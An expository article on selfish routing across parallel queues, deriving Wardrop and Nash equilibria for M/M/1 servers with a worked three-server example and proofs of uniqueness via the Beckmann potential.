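# Selfish routing and Nash equilibrium in random load balancing across parallel queues

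## Users, servers and random splitting of traffic

Selfish routing in parallel queues is a problem in both queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect other people. Many users send jobs to the same set of parallel servers, some faster than others. Each job goes to one server and stays there until it is finished. Users pick a server for each job at random, with probabilities they choose themselves, without knowing the current queue lengths. Every user wants short delays, but each user's jobs lengthen the delays of the others. The theory predicts how the traffic will divide among the servers and how much worse the result will be than what a central planner could arrange.

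Large computing facilities are the usual example. Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues (2014), in *Is Price of Anarchy the Right Measure for Load-Balancing Games?*, point out that Akamai, a company that delivers web content, disclosed in March 2012 that it ran 105,000 servers. At that scale, routing every job centrally is difficult or even impossible. Independent routing decisions need no coordination and cope well with failures, but decisions that are sensible individually can together use the servers poorly.

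A server's *service rate*, μ, is the number of jobs per second it completes when it is always busy. The *total traffic*, λ, is the number of jobs per second that all users together send. A *split* is a division of that traffic among the servers, and a server's *load*, x, is the part it receives. *Latency* is the expected time from a job's arrival at a server to its completion, including both waiting and service. Many queueing theorists call this the sojourn time, but Hassin and Haviv call it the waiting time in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, their survey of how customers behave in queues.

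The running example has three servers with service rates of 9, 4 and 1 jobs per second, for a total capacity of 14 jobs per second. A job that has a server to itself takes on average 1/9 of a second (about 0.11 s) at the fast server, 0.25 s at the middle one and 1 s at the slow one. These times are the *unloaded latencies*. Every user would choose the fast server if latency did not rise with load.

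### What random choice does to the arrivals

Jobs from many users arrive at irregular times, and the standard model for this is the Poisson process. In any very short interval of length δ, a job arrives with probability λδ, regardless of what happened before. Jobs therefore bunch together at some times and leave gaps at others by chance.

The Poisson model suits a large crowd of small users even if no single user's jobs form a Poisson process. Suppose each user sends jobs in some pattern, say one every few minutes. Two jobs that arrive close together will nearly always come from different users, who act independently, so any one user's pattern hardly shows in the total. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* gives this as a rough reason why many small independent streams add up to roughly a Poisson process.

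Suppose each job goes to server 1 with probability p and elsewhere with probability 1 − p, independently of all other jobs. In a short time δ, a job arrives with probability λδ and goes to server 1 with probability p, so server 1 receives a job with probability pλδ, regardless of what happened earlier. These properties define a Poisson process, so arrivals at server 1 are Poisson with rate pλ.

The streams at different servers are also independent of each other, which is less obvious. One might expect a busy minute at server 1 to mean a quiet minute elsewhere. To see that it does not, take the probability that m jobs go to server 1 and k jobs go elsewhere during a time t. It is the Poisson probability of m + k arrivals in all, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly m of them go to server 1:

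[e^(−λt) (λt)^(m+k) / (m+k)!] × [(m+k)! / (m! k!)] p^m (1−p)^k

The factorials (m+k)! cancel, and the rest rearranges into a product:

[e^(−pλt) (pλt)^m / m!] × [e^(−(1−p)λt) ((1−p)λt)^k / k!]

The first factor involves only server 1 and the second only the other servers, so the two job counts are independent. If the total for the minute were known to be ten, seven jobs at server 1 would imply three elsewhere. But the total is random, and its randomness exactly cancels the dependence that a known total would create.

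Each server can be analysed on its own as a single queue with Poisson arrivals at rate x. Independent Poisson streams add up to a Poisson stream, so only the total rate matters, not how the users produce it. All users may choose servers with the same probabilities, as in Haviv and Roughgarden's *The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server* (2006), or some may always go to one server and the rest to another.

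If users could see the queues, they would avoid servers with long lines. Each server's arrivals would then depend on its own state, and the queues would no longer be independent. Strict rotation among three servers, with jobs 1, 4, 7 and so on going to the first, also breaks the Poisson property, because the gaps between arrivals at each server become more regular than in a Poisson process.

### From load to latency

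Little's law relates traffic to delay. In any queueing system, the average number of jobs present, N, equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a job spends there. If a shop receives 60 customers an hour and each stays half an hour, 30 customers are in the shop on average.

To prove Little's law, suppose a server is empty at one moment and empty again T seconds later. Let n be the number of jobs that arrived in between, and let A be the area, in job-seconds, under a graph of the number of jobs present against time. The average number present is A/T, the average time per job is A/n, and the arrival rate is n/T. Since A/T = (n/T) × (A/n), the law follows. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that a customer who stands in line and can be counted is also accumulating minutes of waiting, which is why A appears in both averages. The proof does not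 depend on the order of service or on arrivals being steady through the day.

A formula for latency requires an assumption about how long jobs take. The simplest is that service times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the server's chance of finishing a job in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has already worked on it. Most jobs are then short and a few are long. Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1, where the two Ms stand for "memoryless" arrivals and service and the 1 for a single server.

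Suppose a new job arrives and the server handles jobs in order of arrival. On average N jobs are already there. Each of them needs another 1/μ seconds on average, including the one in progress, since the time already spent on it tells us nothing about the time remaining. The new job then needs 1/μ seconds itself. Write W for the latency:

W = (N + 1)/μ

Little's law gives N = xW. Substituting, μW = xW + 1, and therefore

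W = 1/(μ − x)

The N in the first equation is the average number of jobs present when a job arrives, while the N in Little's law is the average over all time. With Poisson arrivals the two are equal, because the time at which a job arrives does not depend on the state of the queue. With other arrival processes they can differ. For example, if one job arrived exactly every second and each needed 0.9 seconds of work, the server would be busy 90% of the time, yet every arriving job would find it idle.

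The quantity μ − x is the server's *spare capacity*, and latency is simply one divided by it. For the fast server of the example, with μ = 9, the formula gives these values:

| Load (jobs per second) | Share of time busy | Average number of jobs present | Latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 67% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 89% | 8 | 1.00 |
| 8.5 | 94% | 17 | 2.00 |
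| 8.9 | 99% | 89 | 10.00 |

The first six jobs per second add 0.22 s to the latency. The next two add 0.67 s, and another half job per second adds a full second. Even at a load of 8, the server is idle a ninth of the time. A queue still forms because arrivals and service times vary, and the server cannot use earlier idle time to serve a later cluster of jobs. The queue length also varies widely around its average. The probability that exactly n jobs are present is (1 − x/μ)(x/μ)^n, so at a load of 8 almost a third of arriving jobs find ten or more ahead of them.

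All these figures describe the long run, after the effects of starting up have worn off, and a queue settles into this state only if x is smaller than μ. At x = μ the queue grows without limit, because the server can never make up for time it spent idle. The whole system can be stable only if total traffic λ stays below the sum of the service rates, which is 14 in the example. If λ reached 14, any split would leave at least one server with a load at or above its rate. Below 14, some splits keep every server stable, but others do not. Users who chose among the three servers with equal probability would overload the slow one as soon as λ reached 3, with more than three quarters of the total capacity unused.

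### Jobs of uneven length

Real service times are often not exponential. Some systems handle jobs that are all alike, and others handle a mass of tiny jobs and a few enormous ones. For a server that takes jobs in order of arrival, the effect on latency depends on a single further number, the coefficient of variation c, which is the standard deviation of the service times divided by their mean. The latency is

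1/μ + (1 + c²)x / (2μ(μ − x))

The first term is the job's own service time and the second is its time in the queue. Myers's derivation in *The M/G/1 Queue* (the G stands for a "general" distribution of service times) follows the same lines as the one above, except that the job in progress needs separate treatment. When a new job arrives, the average time remaining on the job in progress is more than 1/(2μ), half the average service time, because a new arrival is more likely to fall within a long job than within a short one.

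Suppose half the jobs take 1 second and half take 9. The mean is 5 seconds, but the server spends nine tenths of its working time on the long jobs. When an arrival interrupts a job at a random point, half of that job remains on average, so the expected remainder is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.1 seconds, not 2.5 seconds, which is half the mean job length. In general the expected remainder is (1 + c²)/(2μ), which is where the factor 1 + c² comes from.

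For an exponential distribution, c = 1 and the formula becomes 1/μ + x/(μ(μ − x)), which simplifies to 1/(μ − x). With identical jobs, c = 0 and the waiting time in the queue is exactly half as long as in the exponential case, a comparison Modiano makes in lecture slides on the same formula. At the fast server with a load of 6, latency is 0.22 s for identical jobs, 0.33 s for exponential ones and 0.67 s when c = 2. In every case, latency is 1/μ on an empty server and goes to infinity as the load approaches μ.

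Many computers switch rapidly among all the jobs present instead of taking them one at a time, so each of n jobs runs at 1/n of full speed. Under this scheme, called processor sharing, the latency is 1/(μ − x) for any distribution of service times. Uneven service times no longer add to the latency, because short jobs do not get stuck behind long ones.

Bonald and Proutiere's *Insensitivity in processor-sharing networks* proves the fact behind the exact result, which is that a job's expected time at the server is proportional to its work. The proof covers a broad class of networks, of which one server of fixed speed is the simplest. Let k be the ratio of a job's expected time at the server to the time it would take alone. A very short job finishes before the number of other jobs has time to change, and it shares the server with N others on average, so k = 1 + N. The average job takes k/μ seconds,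 so N = xk/μ by Little's law. Solving for k gives μ/(μ − x), and dividing by μ gives a latency of 1/(μ − x). This derivation uses only the mean of the service times. We can check k by considering a very long job, which gets the share 1 − x/μ of the server's time that the other jobs leave free and so takes μ/(μ − x) times as long as it would alone.

The simple formula applies both to servers that process jobs with exponentially distributed sizes in order of arrival and to servers that share their time among jobs with any size distribution.

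### Origins in road traffic

The problem is older than computer networks. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, asked how a stream of vehicles would divide itself among alternative routes between two places. He assumed that speed falls linearly with flow, which gives a journey time of b/(1 − q/p), where q is the flow, b is the journey time at zero flow and p is the flow at which the formula becomes infinite. Setting b = 1/μ and p = μ gives the M/M/1 latency. He then compared two rules for dividing the traffic: drivers settle where all the routes in use take equally long, or the average journey time is as short as possible. He also multiplied flow by journey time to count the vehicles on a route, nine years before Little published his general proof of this relation. Hassin and Haviv credit a 1969 paper by P. Naor with making the conflict between individual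 and common interest explicit in queueing theory. Bell and Stidham (1983), in *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers*, studied this conflict for parallel servers whose customers choose without observing the congestion. Their model allows non-exponential service times if all servers have the same coefficient of variation. They found that individuals overload the servers with the lowest cost when empty, which are the fastest servers if waiting costs the same per second everywhere.

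### Ten jobs per second on three servers

If each server received traffic in proportion to its service rate, users would switch servers, because the faster servers would have lower latency. With total traffic of 10 jobs per second, the loads are about 6.43, 2.86 and 0.71 jobs per second, and each server is busy 71% of the time. The latency is 0.39 s at the fast server, 0.88 s at the middle one and 3.5 s at the slow one, and the average over all jobs is 0.75 s.

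A single server with a rate of 14 would handle the same traffic with an average latency of 0.25 s. Haviv and Roughgarden note that a proportional split among n servers always gives n times the average latency of a single server with their combined rate, even if the servers are unequal. Part of the delay therefore comes from having separate queues, since an idle fast server cannot help with a line at a slow one. No choice of probabilities will remove this delay entirely.

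Under the proportional split, a user sends one job in fourteen to the slow server, where it takes nine times as long as a job at the fast server. The user is free to send that job elsewhere.

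## The equilibrium: no user gains by switching servers

Under a proportional split, jobs take longer at the slow server, and users who notice this will stop sending jobs there. Each user who moves lengthens the queue at a faster server, so the gain from moving shrinks as more users move. The moves can stop only when no user can shorten their own latency by changing servers. The split at that point is the *selfish equilibrium*.

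The definition is easy to check when all users are small. A small user sends too few jobs to change any server's latency noticeably, so the user can take the latencies as given and compare them. A split is then an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. All active servers have the same latency, W.
2. Every idle server has an unloaded latency of at least W.

At equilibrium, all active servers have the same mean response time W, and no idle server could finish a lone job in less than W on average. If one active server were slower than another, its users would gain by moving. If an idle server could finish a lone job faster than W, the first user to try it would gain. When both conditions hold, no user gains by switching, because a job would take at least W on average at any other server.

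These are Wardrop's conditions for routes. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, find the same idea in earlier work by Kohl and Knight, and describe the equilibrium as the steady state that travellers reach after adjusting their routes.

Wardrop required an unused route to be strictly slower than the routes in use, while *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) allows a tie. The difference matters at isolated traffic levels. If 5 jobs per second all go to the fast server, each takes 1/(9 − 5) = 0.25 s, which is exactly the unloaded latency of the middle server. Under Wardrop's wording, this tie means the split is not an equilibrium. No other split is one either, because any traffic on the middle server makes it slower than the fast one. If ties are allowed, sending every job to the fast server is an equilibrium.

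### Flows and strategies

Wardrop's conditions involve only loads and latencies, whereas a Nash equilibrium is defined by individual choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In random load balancing, a strategy gives the probability of choosing each server. The equilibrium is symmetric if everyone uses the same probabilities, and Haviv and Roughgarden use this symmetric version for the queueing model.

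Suppose everyone else picks server i with probability q_i, which puts a load of λq_i on it. A user who picks the servers with probabilities p_i instead can expect a latency of

T(p, q) = p₁/(μ₁ − λq₁) + p₂/(μ₂ − λq₂) + p₃/(μ₃ − λq₃)

The probabilities q form a symmetric Nash equilibrium if no choice of p makes T(p, q) smaller than T(q, q). Hassin and Haviv describe such a strategy as a best response against itself.

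T is a weighted average of the three server latencies, and the user chooses the weights. The user minimizes T only by putting all the weight on servers with the lowest latency. So if q is a best response against itself, every server with q_i > 0 has the lowest latency, and the others are at least as slow. Substituting x_i = λq_i gives Wardrop's two conditions, so both definitions give the same split.

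The versions rest on different assumptions. The Nash version needs players who correctly judge what the others' strategies imply for each server. It also needs a steady state, because Hassin and Haviv assume that users judge servers by the long-run latency that everyone's current strategy produces. The first user to arrive after the servers start up would judge differently, because a job at an empty fast server takes only 0.11 s.

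Wardrop's version treats traffic as a fluid that can be divided arbitrarily finely and each server's latency as a known function of its load, so it needs no players or probabilities. Both versions assume that users care only about time, though Wardrop noted that road conditions and driving comfort also influence real drivers.

In Haviv and Roughgarden's model, each customer has one job and picks a server at random, so the q_i are probabilities. In Grosu and Chronopoulos's *Noncooperative load balancing in distributed systems* (2005), each user has a stream of jobs and chooses what fraction to send to each computer, so the q_i are fractions. Game theorists call the first a mixed strategy and the second a pure one. For a given total load, the server's latency is the same in both models because independent random routing produces Poisson arrivals.

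Users do not have to behave alike in equilibrium. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, consider n equal players who choose between two identical roads. In equilibrium, all of them can toss a coin, half can always take one road and half the other, or some can commit to a road while the rest randomise. As n grows, all these equilibria approach the same even split. Wardrop's conditions determine how much traffic each road or server gets, but not which users it comes from.

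### Loads and latency at equilibrium

For M/M/1 servers, equal latency means equal spare capacity, because latency is 1/(μ − x). This makes the equilibrium easy to calculate. Suppose k servers are active and their service rates add up to S. Each has spare capacity

μ_i − x_i = 1/W

Adding this up over the k active servers gives S − λ on the left, since their loads must add up to λ, and k/W on the right. Therefore

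W = k/(S − λ)

x_i = μ_i − (S − λ)/k

The active servers share the total spare capacity equally, whatever their speeds. Wardrop's equation for the common journey time on j routes, t = (p₁b₁ + … + p_jb_j)/(p₁ + … + p_j − Q), already implies this result. Q is the total flow, and b_i and p_i are the constants in his journey-time formula. For an M/M/1 server, b_i = 1/μ_i and p_i = μ_i, so each product p_ib_i equals 1 and the numerator is j, the number of routes in use.

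The formulas require the number of active servers, which one finds by trying the fastest server alone, then the fastest two, and so on. No other sets need checking, because a server cannot be active while a faster one is idle. All active servers have the same spare capacity, d. An active server must have a service rate above d to have any load, and an idle server must have a rate of at most d, or users would switch to it.

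Take λ = 8 in the running example.

- **Fast server only.** The load is 8 and the latency is 1/(9 − 8) = 1 s. An empty middle server would finish a job in 0.25 s, so users would move there.
- **All three servers.** The total rate is 14, which leaves spare capacity of (14 − 8)/3 = 2 at each server. The loads would be 7, 2 and −1, and a negative load is impossible. The slow server has a rate of only 1, so it cannot have 2 jobs per second to spare.
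- **Fast and middle servers.** The total rate is 13, which leaves (13 − 8)/2 = 2.5 at each. The loads are 6.5 and 1.5, and W = 0.4 s. A job at the slow server would take at least 1 s, so nobody wants to go there.

At equilibrium, therefore, 13 out of 16 jobs go to the fast server and 3 out of 16 to the middle one, and no other split of this traffic meets both conditions. If jobs run in order of arrival, the average job's 0.4 s consists of 0.29 s waiting and 0.11 s running at the fast server, and 0.15 s waiting and 0.25 s running at the middle server.

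Latency is equal only on average. The middle server is idle 62.5% of the time, so many jobs wait at the fast server while the middle one is free. Their senders would have gained by going elsewhere, but could not have known this when they chose a server.

Since the two active servers are equally good, a single user could send every job to either one and lose nothing. Either choice is a best response, but it would not be an equilibrium if everyone made it. For example, sending all 8 jobs per second to the middle server would overload it.

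If all users drift away from the probabilities 13/16 and 3/16 in either direction, each has a reason to move back. For example, if they drift to 7/8 and 1/8, the loads become 7 and 1, and latency rises to 0.5 s at the fast server and falls to 0.33 s at the middle one. Users who drifted now average 0.479 s. A user who kept the original probabilities would average 0.469 s, and one who sent everything to the middle server would do better still. The mixture of 13/16 and 3/16 is what Hassin and Haviv call *evolutionarily stable*, meaning an equilibrium strategy that does better against any rival best response than the rival does against itself.

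The two equilibrium conditions do not depend on exponential service times, but the formula for W does. If all jobs are the same size and each server takes them in order of arrival, the equilibrium loads at λ = 8 are about 6.92 and 1.08, and the common latency is about 0.30 s. The spare capacities are then unequal, at about 2.08 and 2.92. Under processor sharing, latency is 1/(μ − x) for any mix of job sizes, so the equilibrium loads are again 6.5 and 1.5.

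### How small the users must be

Real users are finite in number, so the fluid model is an approximation. Haurie and Marcotte studied networks in which each player can split traffic among several routes, and proved that Nash equilibria approach the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. In Cominetti and Scarsini's paper, each player must send all their traffic on one route but may choose it at random. As the largest player's share of the traffic goes to zero, the random loads in every Nash equilibrium converge to the Wardrop equilibrium loads.

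Users' independent choices average out when each user controls only a small share of the traffic. If user i controls traffic w_i, the variance of a server's load is at most a quarter of the sum of the w_i². Suppose 1,000 users send 0.008 jobs per second each, 8 in total, and each picks one server and stays there. The standard deviation of a server's load is then at most about 0.13 jobs per second. With 16 users who send 0.5 each, the bound is 1 job per second, which is large for a middle server that carries 1.5 on average.

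The proof assumes that delay is finite at every load. This assumption fails for queues when users could together overload a server. Here they could overload the middle server, so the theorem does not directly cover the example.

Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, model n users who each divide a stream of jobs among M/M/1 servers and take into account how their own stream affects latency. They solve for the symmetric equilibrium when all users send equal traffic, and the spare capacities of the active servers converge as n grows. For λ = 8 and 100 users, their equation gives loads of about 6.48 and 1.52, compared with 6.5 and 1.5 in the fluid model. The fluid model is therefore accurate enough for most purposes when each user sends a hundredth of the traffic.

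### Rules that give a different split

Several other ways of dividing the traffic are easy to mistake for the equilibrium. The table compares them at 8 jobs per second.

| Split | Loads (jobs per second) | Latencies (seconds) | Average latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal load | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 0.16, 0.75, unlimited | unlimited |
| In proportion to speed | 5.14, 2.29, 0.57 | 0.26, 0.58, 2.33 | 0.50 |
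| Selfish equilibrium | 6.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, none | 0.40 |

Splitting the traffic equally among all three servers overloads the slow one. Even if users stopped using that server and split the traffic equally between the other two, the middle server would receive 4 jobs per second, which is its full capacity, so its queue would still grow without limit.

Equal utilisation means that x_i/μ_i, the fraction of time a server is busy, is the same for every server, which is equivalent to splitting the load in proportion to speed. At λ = 8 every server is busy 57% of the time. Under this split, spare capacity is also proportional to speed, so jobs take nine times as long at the slow server as at the fast one, whatever the traffic level. Users would leave the slow server, and some would then leave the middle one until its latency matched that of the fast server.

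At equilibrium the fast server is busy 72% of the time and the middle one 38%. The fast server also has more jobs present on average. By Little's law, it has 6.5 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the middle one has 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Haviv and Roughgarden point out that the equilibrium and the proportional split have the same average latency whenever all the servers are active at equilibrium. At λ = 12, for example, the equilibrium loads are 8.33, 3.33 and 0.33, and the average latency is 1.5 s at every server. The proportional split also averages 1.5 s overall, but jobs average 0.78 s at the fast server and 7 s at the slow one. At λ = 10, where the slow server is idle at equilibrium, the equilibrium averages 0.67 s and the proportional split 0.75 s.

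### One server instead of several

In the formula W = k/(S − λ), W depends on the active servers only through their number and total rate, because users move until every active server has the same spare capacity. At λ = 8, replacing the fast and middle servers with two servers of rate 6.5, or with servers of rates 10 and 3, would leave W at 0.4 s. The loads would differ, but each server would still have a spare capacity of 2.5 jobs per second.

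This holds only while the same number of servers stays active. With rates 11 and 2, the total is still 13, but nobody uses the slower server because its rate is below 2.5. All 8 jobs per second go to the faster server, and W falls to 0.33 s.

A single server with the combined rate S would have a latency of 1/(S − λ), which is k times shorter than at equilibrium. At λ = 8, one server of rate 13 would take 0.2 s per job instead of 0.4 s. The merged server is faster because it has all the spare capacity, while each separate server has only a k-th of it. It also runs a lone job at rate 13 instead of 9 or 4.

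Although W grows with k, opening another server never slows users down, because they use it only if it lowers their latency. If users go to a new server of rate μ, W changes from k/(S − λ) to (k + 1)/(S + μ − λ). This lowers W, and users switch, exactly when μ is greater than (S − λ)/k, the current spare capacity of each active server. At λ = 8, a fourth server of rate 2 would stay empty. A fourth server of rate 3 would receive a third of a job per second and lower everyone's latency from 0.4 s to 0.375 s.

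## Why there is only one equilibrium

At 8 jobs per second, we tried the possible sets of active servers and found exactly one equilibrium, with loads of 6.5, 1.5 and 0. The three servers have exactly one equilibrium at every traffic level below 14 jobs per second. If several splits met the two equilibrium conditions, knowing the servers and the traffic exactly might not be enough to predict the latency.

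Two different proofs show that the loads are unique when users are small. One adds up the traffic that the servers carry at each possible latency. The other finds a quantity that is smallest at the equilibrium.

### Traffic absorbed at a given latency

Suppose we know the common latency W but not the loads. An active M/M/1 server has a spare capacity of 1/W, so its load is μ − 1/W. If this is zero or negative, the server is idle. The load is therefore the positive part of μ − 1/W, written (μ − 1/W)⁺, which is the number itself if it is above zero and zero otherwise. The three servers together absorb

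G(W) = (9 − 1/W)⁺ + (4 − 1/W)⁺ + (1 − 1/W)⁺

| Common latency W (seconds) | Fast server | Middle server | Slow server | Total absorbed, G(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 13.7 |

Once the latency W exceeds 1/9 of a second, G is strictly increasing, because the fast server carries more traffic as W grows and the others never carry less. G is also continuous and approaches 14, so every traffic level between 0 and 14 occurs at exactly one W, which determines all three loads.

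The argument works for other queues too. Let ℓ_i(x) be the latency of server i at load x, and assume that it is continuous and strictly increasing, and that it grows without bound as x approaches the server's capacity.

1. If W is above the unloaded latency ℓ_i(0), exactly one load gives latency W. Continuity ensures that there is such a load, and strict increase rules out a second one.
2. If W is at or below ℓ_i(0), the server must be idle, because any traffic would push its latency above W.
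3. W therefore determines every load, and the total rises continuously and strictly from zero to the combined capacity.
4. The total equals λ at one value of W only.

The same reasoning applies when traffic depends on delay. If users send fewer jobs when latency is high, the offered traffic falls as W rises while the absorbed traffic grows, so the two can be equal at only one value of W. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) similarly assumed that drivers' demand for trips does not increase with cost, and stated that a stable equilibrium then exists.

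### A quantity that selfish moves reduce

Beckmann and McGuire's paper was a verbal outline. The mathematics appeared in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956), which they wrote with Christopher Winsten. In *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) describe the book's central result, that the equilibrium of a road network also solves a minimisation problem. The book's model let the number of trips vary with cost, but the idea is easier to follow with fixed total traffic.

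For each server, take the area under its latency curve from zero up to its current load, and add the areas:

Φ(x) = ∫₀^x₁ ℓ₁(z) dz + ∫₀^x₂ ℓ₂(z) dz + ∫₀^x₃ ℓ₃(z) dz

Φ is often called the Beckmann potential, a name that *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) still uses. Total delay counts every job at its server's final latency, whereas Φ counts each small amount of traffic at the latency the server had when that traffic was added. At the equilibrium for λ = 8, total delay is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 and Φ is about 1.75.

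Suppose a small amount of traffic, ε, moves from server i to server j. The area under server i's latency curve shrinks by about ε × ℓ_i(x_i), and the area under server j's grows by about ε × ℓ_j(x_j). Φ therefore changes by about ε times the change in the movers' latency, so it falls whenever moving lowers their latency. At a split that minimizes Φ, no user can gain by moving, so that split is an equilibrium.

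To show that there is no other, compare an equilibrium x with any different split y of the same traffic. If server i has more load under y, its latency over the extra stretch is above ℓ_i(x_i), so its area grows by more than ℓ_i(x_i) × (y_i − x_i). If it has less load, its latency over the missing stretch is below ℓ_i(x_i), so the area shrinks by less than ℓ_i(x_i) × (x_i − y_i). Adding up the servers gives

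Φ(y) − Φ(x) > [ℓ₁(x₁)y₁ + ℓ₂(x₂)y₂ + ℓ₃(x₃)y₃] − [ℓ₁(x₁)x₁ + ℓ₂(x₂)x₂ + ℓ₃(x₃)x₃]

The latencies on the right are those at the equilibrium x. The second bracket equals Wλ, because every job has latency W at x. The first bracket is at least Wλ, because no server has latency below W, so Φ(y) is larger than Φ(x). If there were two equilibria, each would have a smaller Φ than the other, which is impossible.

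When latencies strictly increase, Φ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards along the straight line between any two splits. It therefore cannot have two separate minima.

### The product of spare capacities

For an M/M/1 server, the area under 1/(μ − z) from 0 to x is ln μ − ln(μ − x). Adding up the three servers,

Φ = ln(μ₁μ₂μ₃) − ln[(μ₁ − x₁)(μ₂ − x₂)(μ₃ − x₃)]

The service rates are fixed, so Φ is smallest when the product of the spare capacities is largest. The table compares four ways to split 8 jobs per second. An idle server's spare capacity is its whole service rate, so the slow server contributes a factor of 1 to the product when idle.

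| Split | Spare capacities | Product | Φ | Average latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast server only | 1, 4, 1 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to speed | 3.86, 1.71, 0.43 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 0.50 |
| Optimal split | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.375 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 0.40 |

Φ does not measure how well the system performs. The optimal split has a lower average latency than the equilibrium but a higher Φ. Sending everything to the fast server has a lower Φ than the proportional split but twice its average latency.

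The product also explains why active servers have equal spare capacity. Total spare capacity is 14 − 8 = 6 for any split that keeps the servers stable. A product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, which would mean 2 each. The slow server can have at most 1, so the product is largest when the other two share the remaining 5 equally.

Altman, Ayesta and Prabhu (2009), in *Load Balancing in Processor Sharing Systems*, derived this result for servers that share their time among jobs, with several job sizes and a cost weight for each server. Their product uses the fraction of time each server is idle, 1 − x/μ, which gives the same split, and the weights become exponents. They call the outcome *proportionally fair*, meaning that switching to any other division produces percentage changes that add up to zero or less. For example, sending 0.2 jobs per second to the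 slow server would change the spare capacities from 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to 2.6, 2.6 and 0.8. These are changes of +4%, +4% and −20%, which add up to −12%.

Cominetti and colleagues, in their study of how the price of anarchy varies with demand, prove that the minimum of the potential Φ grows with total traffic λ at a rate equal to the common latency W. In the example, raising λ from 8 to 8.1 raises the minimum from 1.751 to 1.791, a slope of 0.4. Minimising over latencies instead of loads also gives the equilibrium, and *Network Congestion Control with Markovian Multipath Routing* (2011) applies this approach to general networks. For parallel servers, the function to minimise has slope G(W) − λ, and setting this to zero gives G(W) = λ again.

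### Stability and continuity

Both proofs require the total traffic λ to be below the total capacity of 14. At λ = 14, no finite W satisfies G(W) = λ, and Φ is infinite for every split. When λ is below 14, Φ goes to infinity as any server approaches its capacity, so its minimum lies at a split where all servers are stable.

An equilibrium may not exist if a server's latency is not a continuous function of its load. Suppose server A has a latency of 1 + x/10 at loads x up to 1, and 3 + x/10 above that, because its memory is full and it has to use a disk. Server B has a latency of 2 + x/10 at load x, and total traffic is 2. If A's load is at most 1, A is faster than B, but B still has traffic. If A's load is above 1, A is slower than B. In both cases some traffic would be faster on the other server, so no split is an equilibrium.

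Loads of 1 and 1 are still an equilibrium in a looser sense. Latency is 2.1 at B and 1.1 at A, but if any group of users moved from B to A, latency at A would jump to more than 3. Correa and Stier-Moses cite De Palma and Nesterov, who showed that equilibria still exist, under suitable definitions, if each latency function takes the lower of its two values at a jump.

### Constant latency

If latency never falls as load rises but may stay flat, all equilibria still have the same common latency W. Suppose one equilibrium had common latency W and another had a higher one, W′. Every server in the second equilibrium would have latency at least W′, so each server that was active in the first, with latency W, must carry more load in the second. Servers that were idle in the first cannot carry less. Total traffic would then be larger in the second equilibrium, which is impossible because both split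 the same λ.

The loads, however, may not be unique. Suppose two services start a fresh machine for each job, so that nobody waits, and a job takes 1 second at either. Every split is then an equilibrium, and Φ equals λ for all of them. The split makes no difference to users, but it matters to an operator who collects a fee at one service. *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (2026) points out the same problem for road tolls, where several equilibria can give different values of the quantity the toll-setter wants to maximise.

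The equilibrium is still unique if only one server has constant latency. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) has an example with 30 vehicles and two roads. One road always takes 50 minutes, and the other takes 45 minutes plus one for each vehicle on it. In equilibrium, 5 vehicles take the second road, which then also takes 50 minutes, and the other 25 must take the first. There can be more than one equilibrium only if at least two servers have latency that is flat at the equilibrium value W.

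### Falling latency

When latency falls with load, even W can be undetermined. Take two servers with latency 1 − x/2 and total traffic of 1. There are three equilibria:

- **(1, 0).** The busy server has a latency of 1/2 and the idle one would take 1, so nobody moves.
- **(0, 1).** The same holds with the servers swapped.
- **(1/2, 1/2).** Both servers have a latency of 3/4.

Both proofs fail here. At W = 3/4, a server can carry a load of 1/2 or be idle, so W no longer determines the loads. The potential is 3/4 at the two lopsided equilibria and reaches its maximum, 7/8, at the even one. Correa and Stier-Moses note that solutions of the minimisation problem are still equilibria when latencies are not monotone, but the problem may have several local minima.

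The even split is also unstable. If the loads drift to 0.6 and 0.4, the latencies become 0.7 and 0.8, and users move to the busier server. If latency increased with load, users would move back toward the even split after a similar drift.

Ordinary queues can behave like this if idle servers switch off. Suppose a server of rate 9 switches off whenever it is empty and takes exactly one second to restart when the next job arrives. At load x, the restarts add (2 + x)/(2 + 2x) seconds to the M/M/1 latency. This delay is a full second when jobs are so rare that each one finds the server off, and it shrinks at higher loads because jobs share restarts. Latency falls from 1.11 s at almost no load to 0.81 s at a load of 2 and 0.80 s at 4, then rises with congestion. With two such servers and 4 jobs per second, users can again settle with all jobs at one server, all at the other, or half at each.

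### Convex latency

When users are small, the equilibrium is unique if latency rises with load. The potential has to be convex, and its slope is latency, so rising latency is enough. People often give convex latency as the reason, but latency does not have to rise faster and faster.

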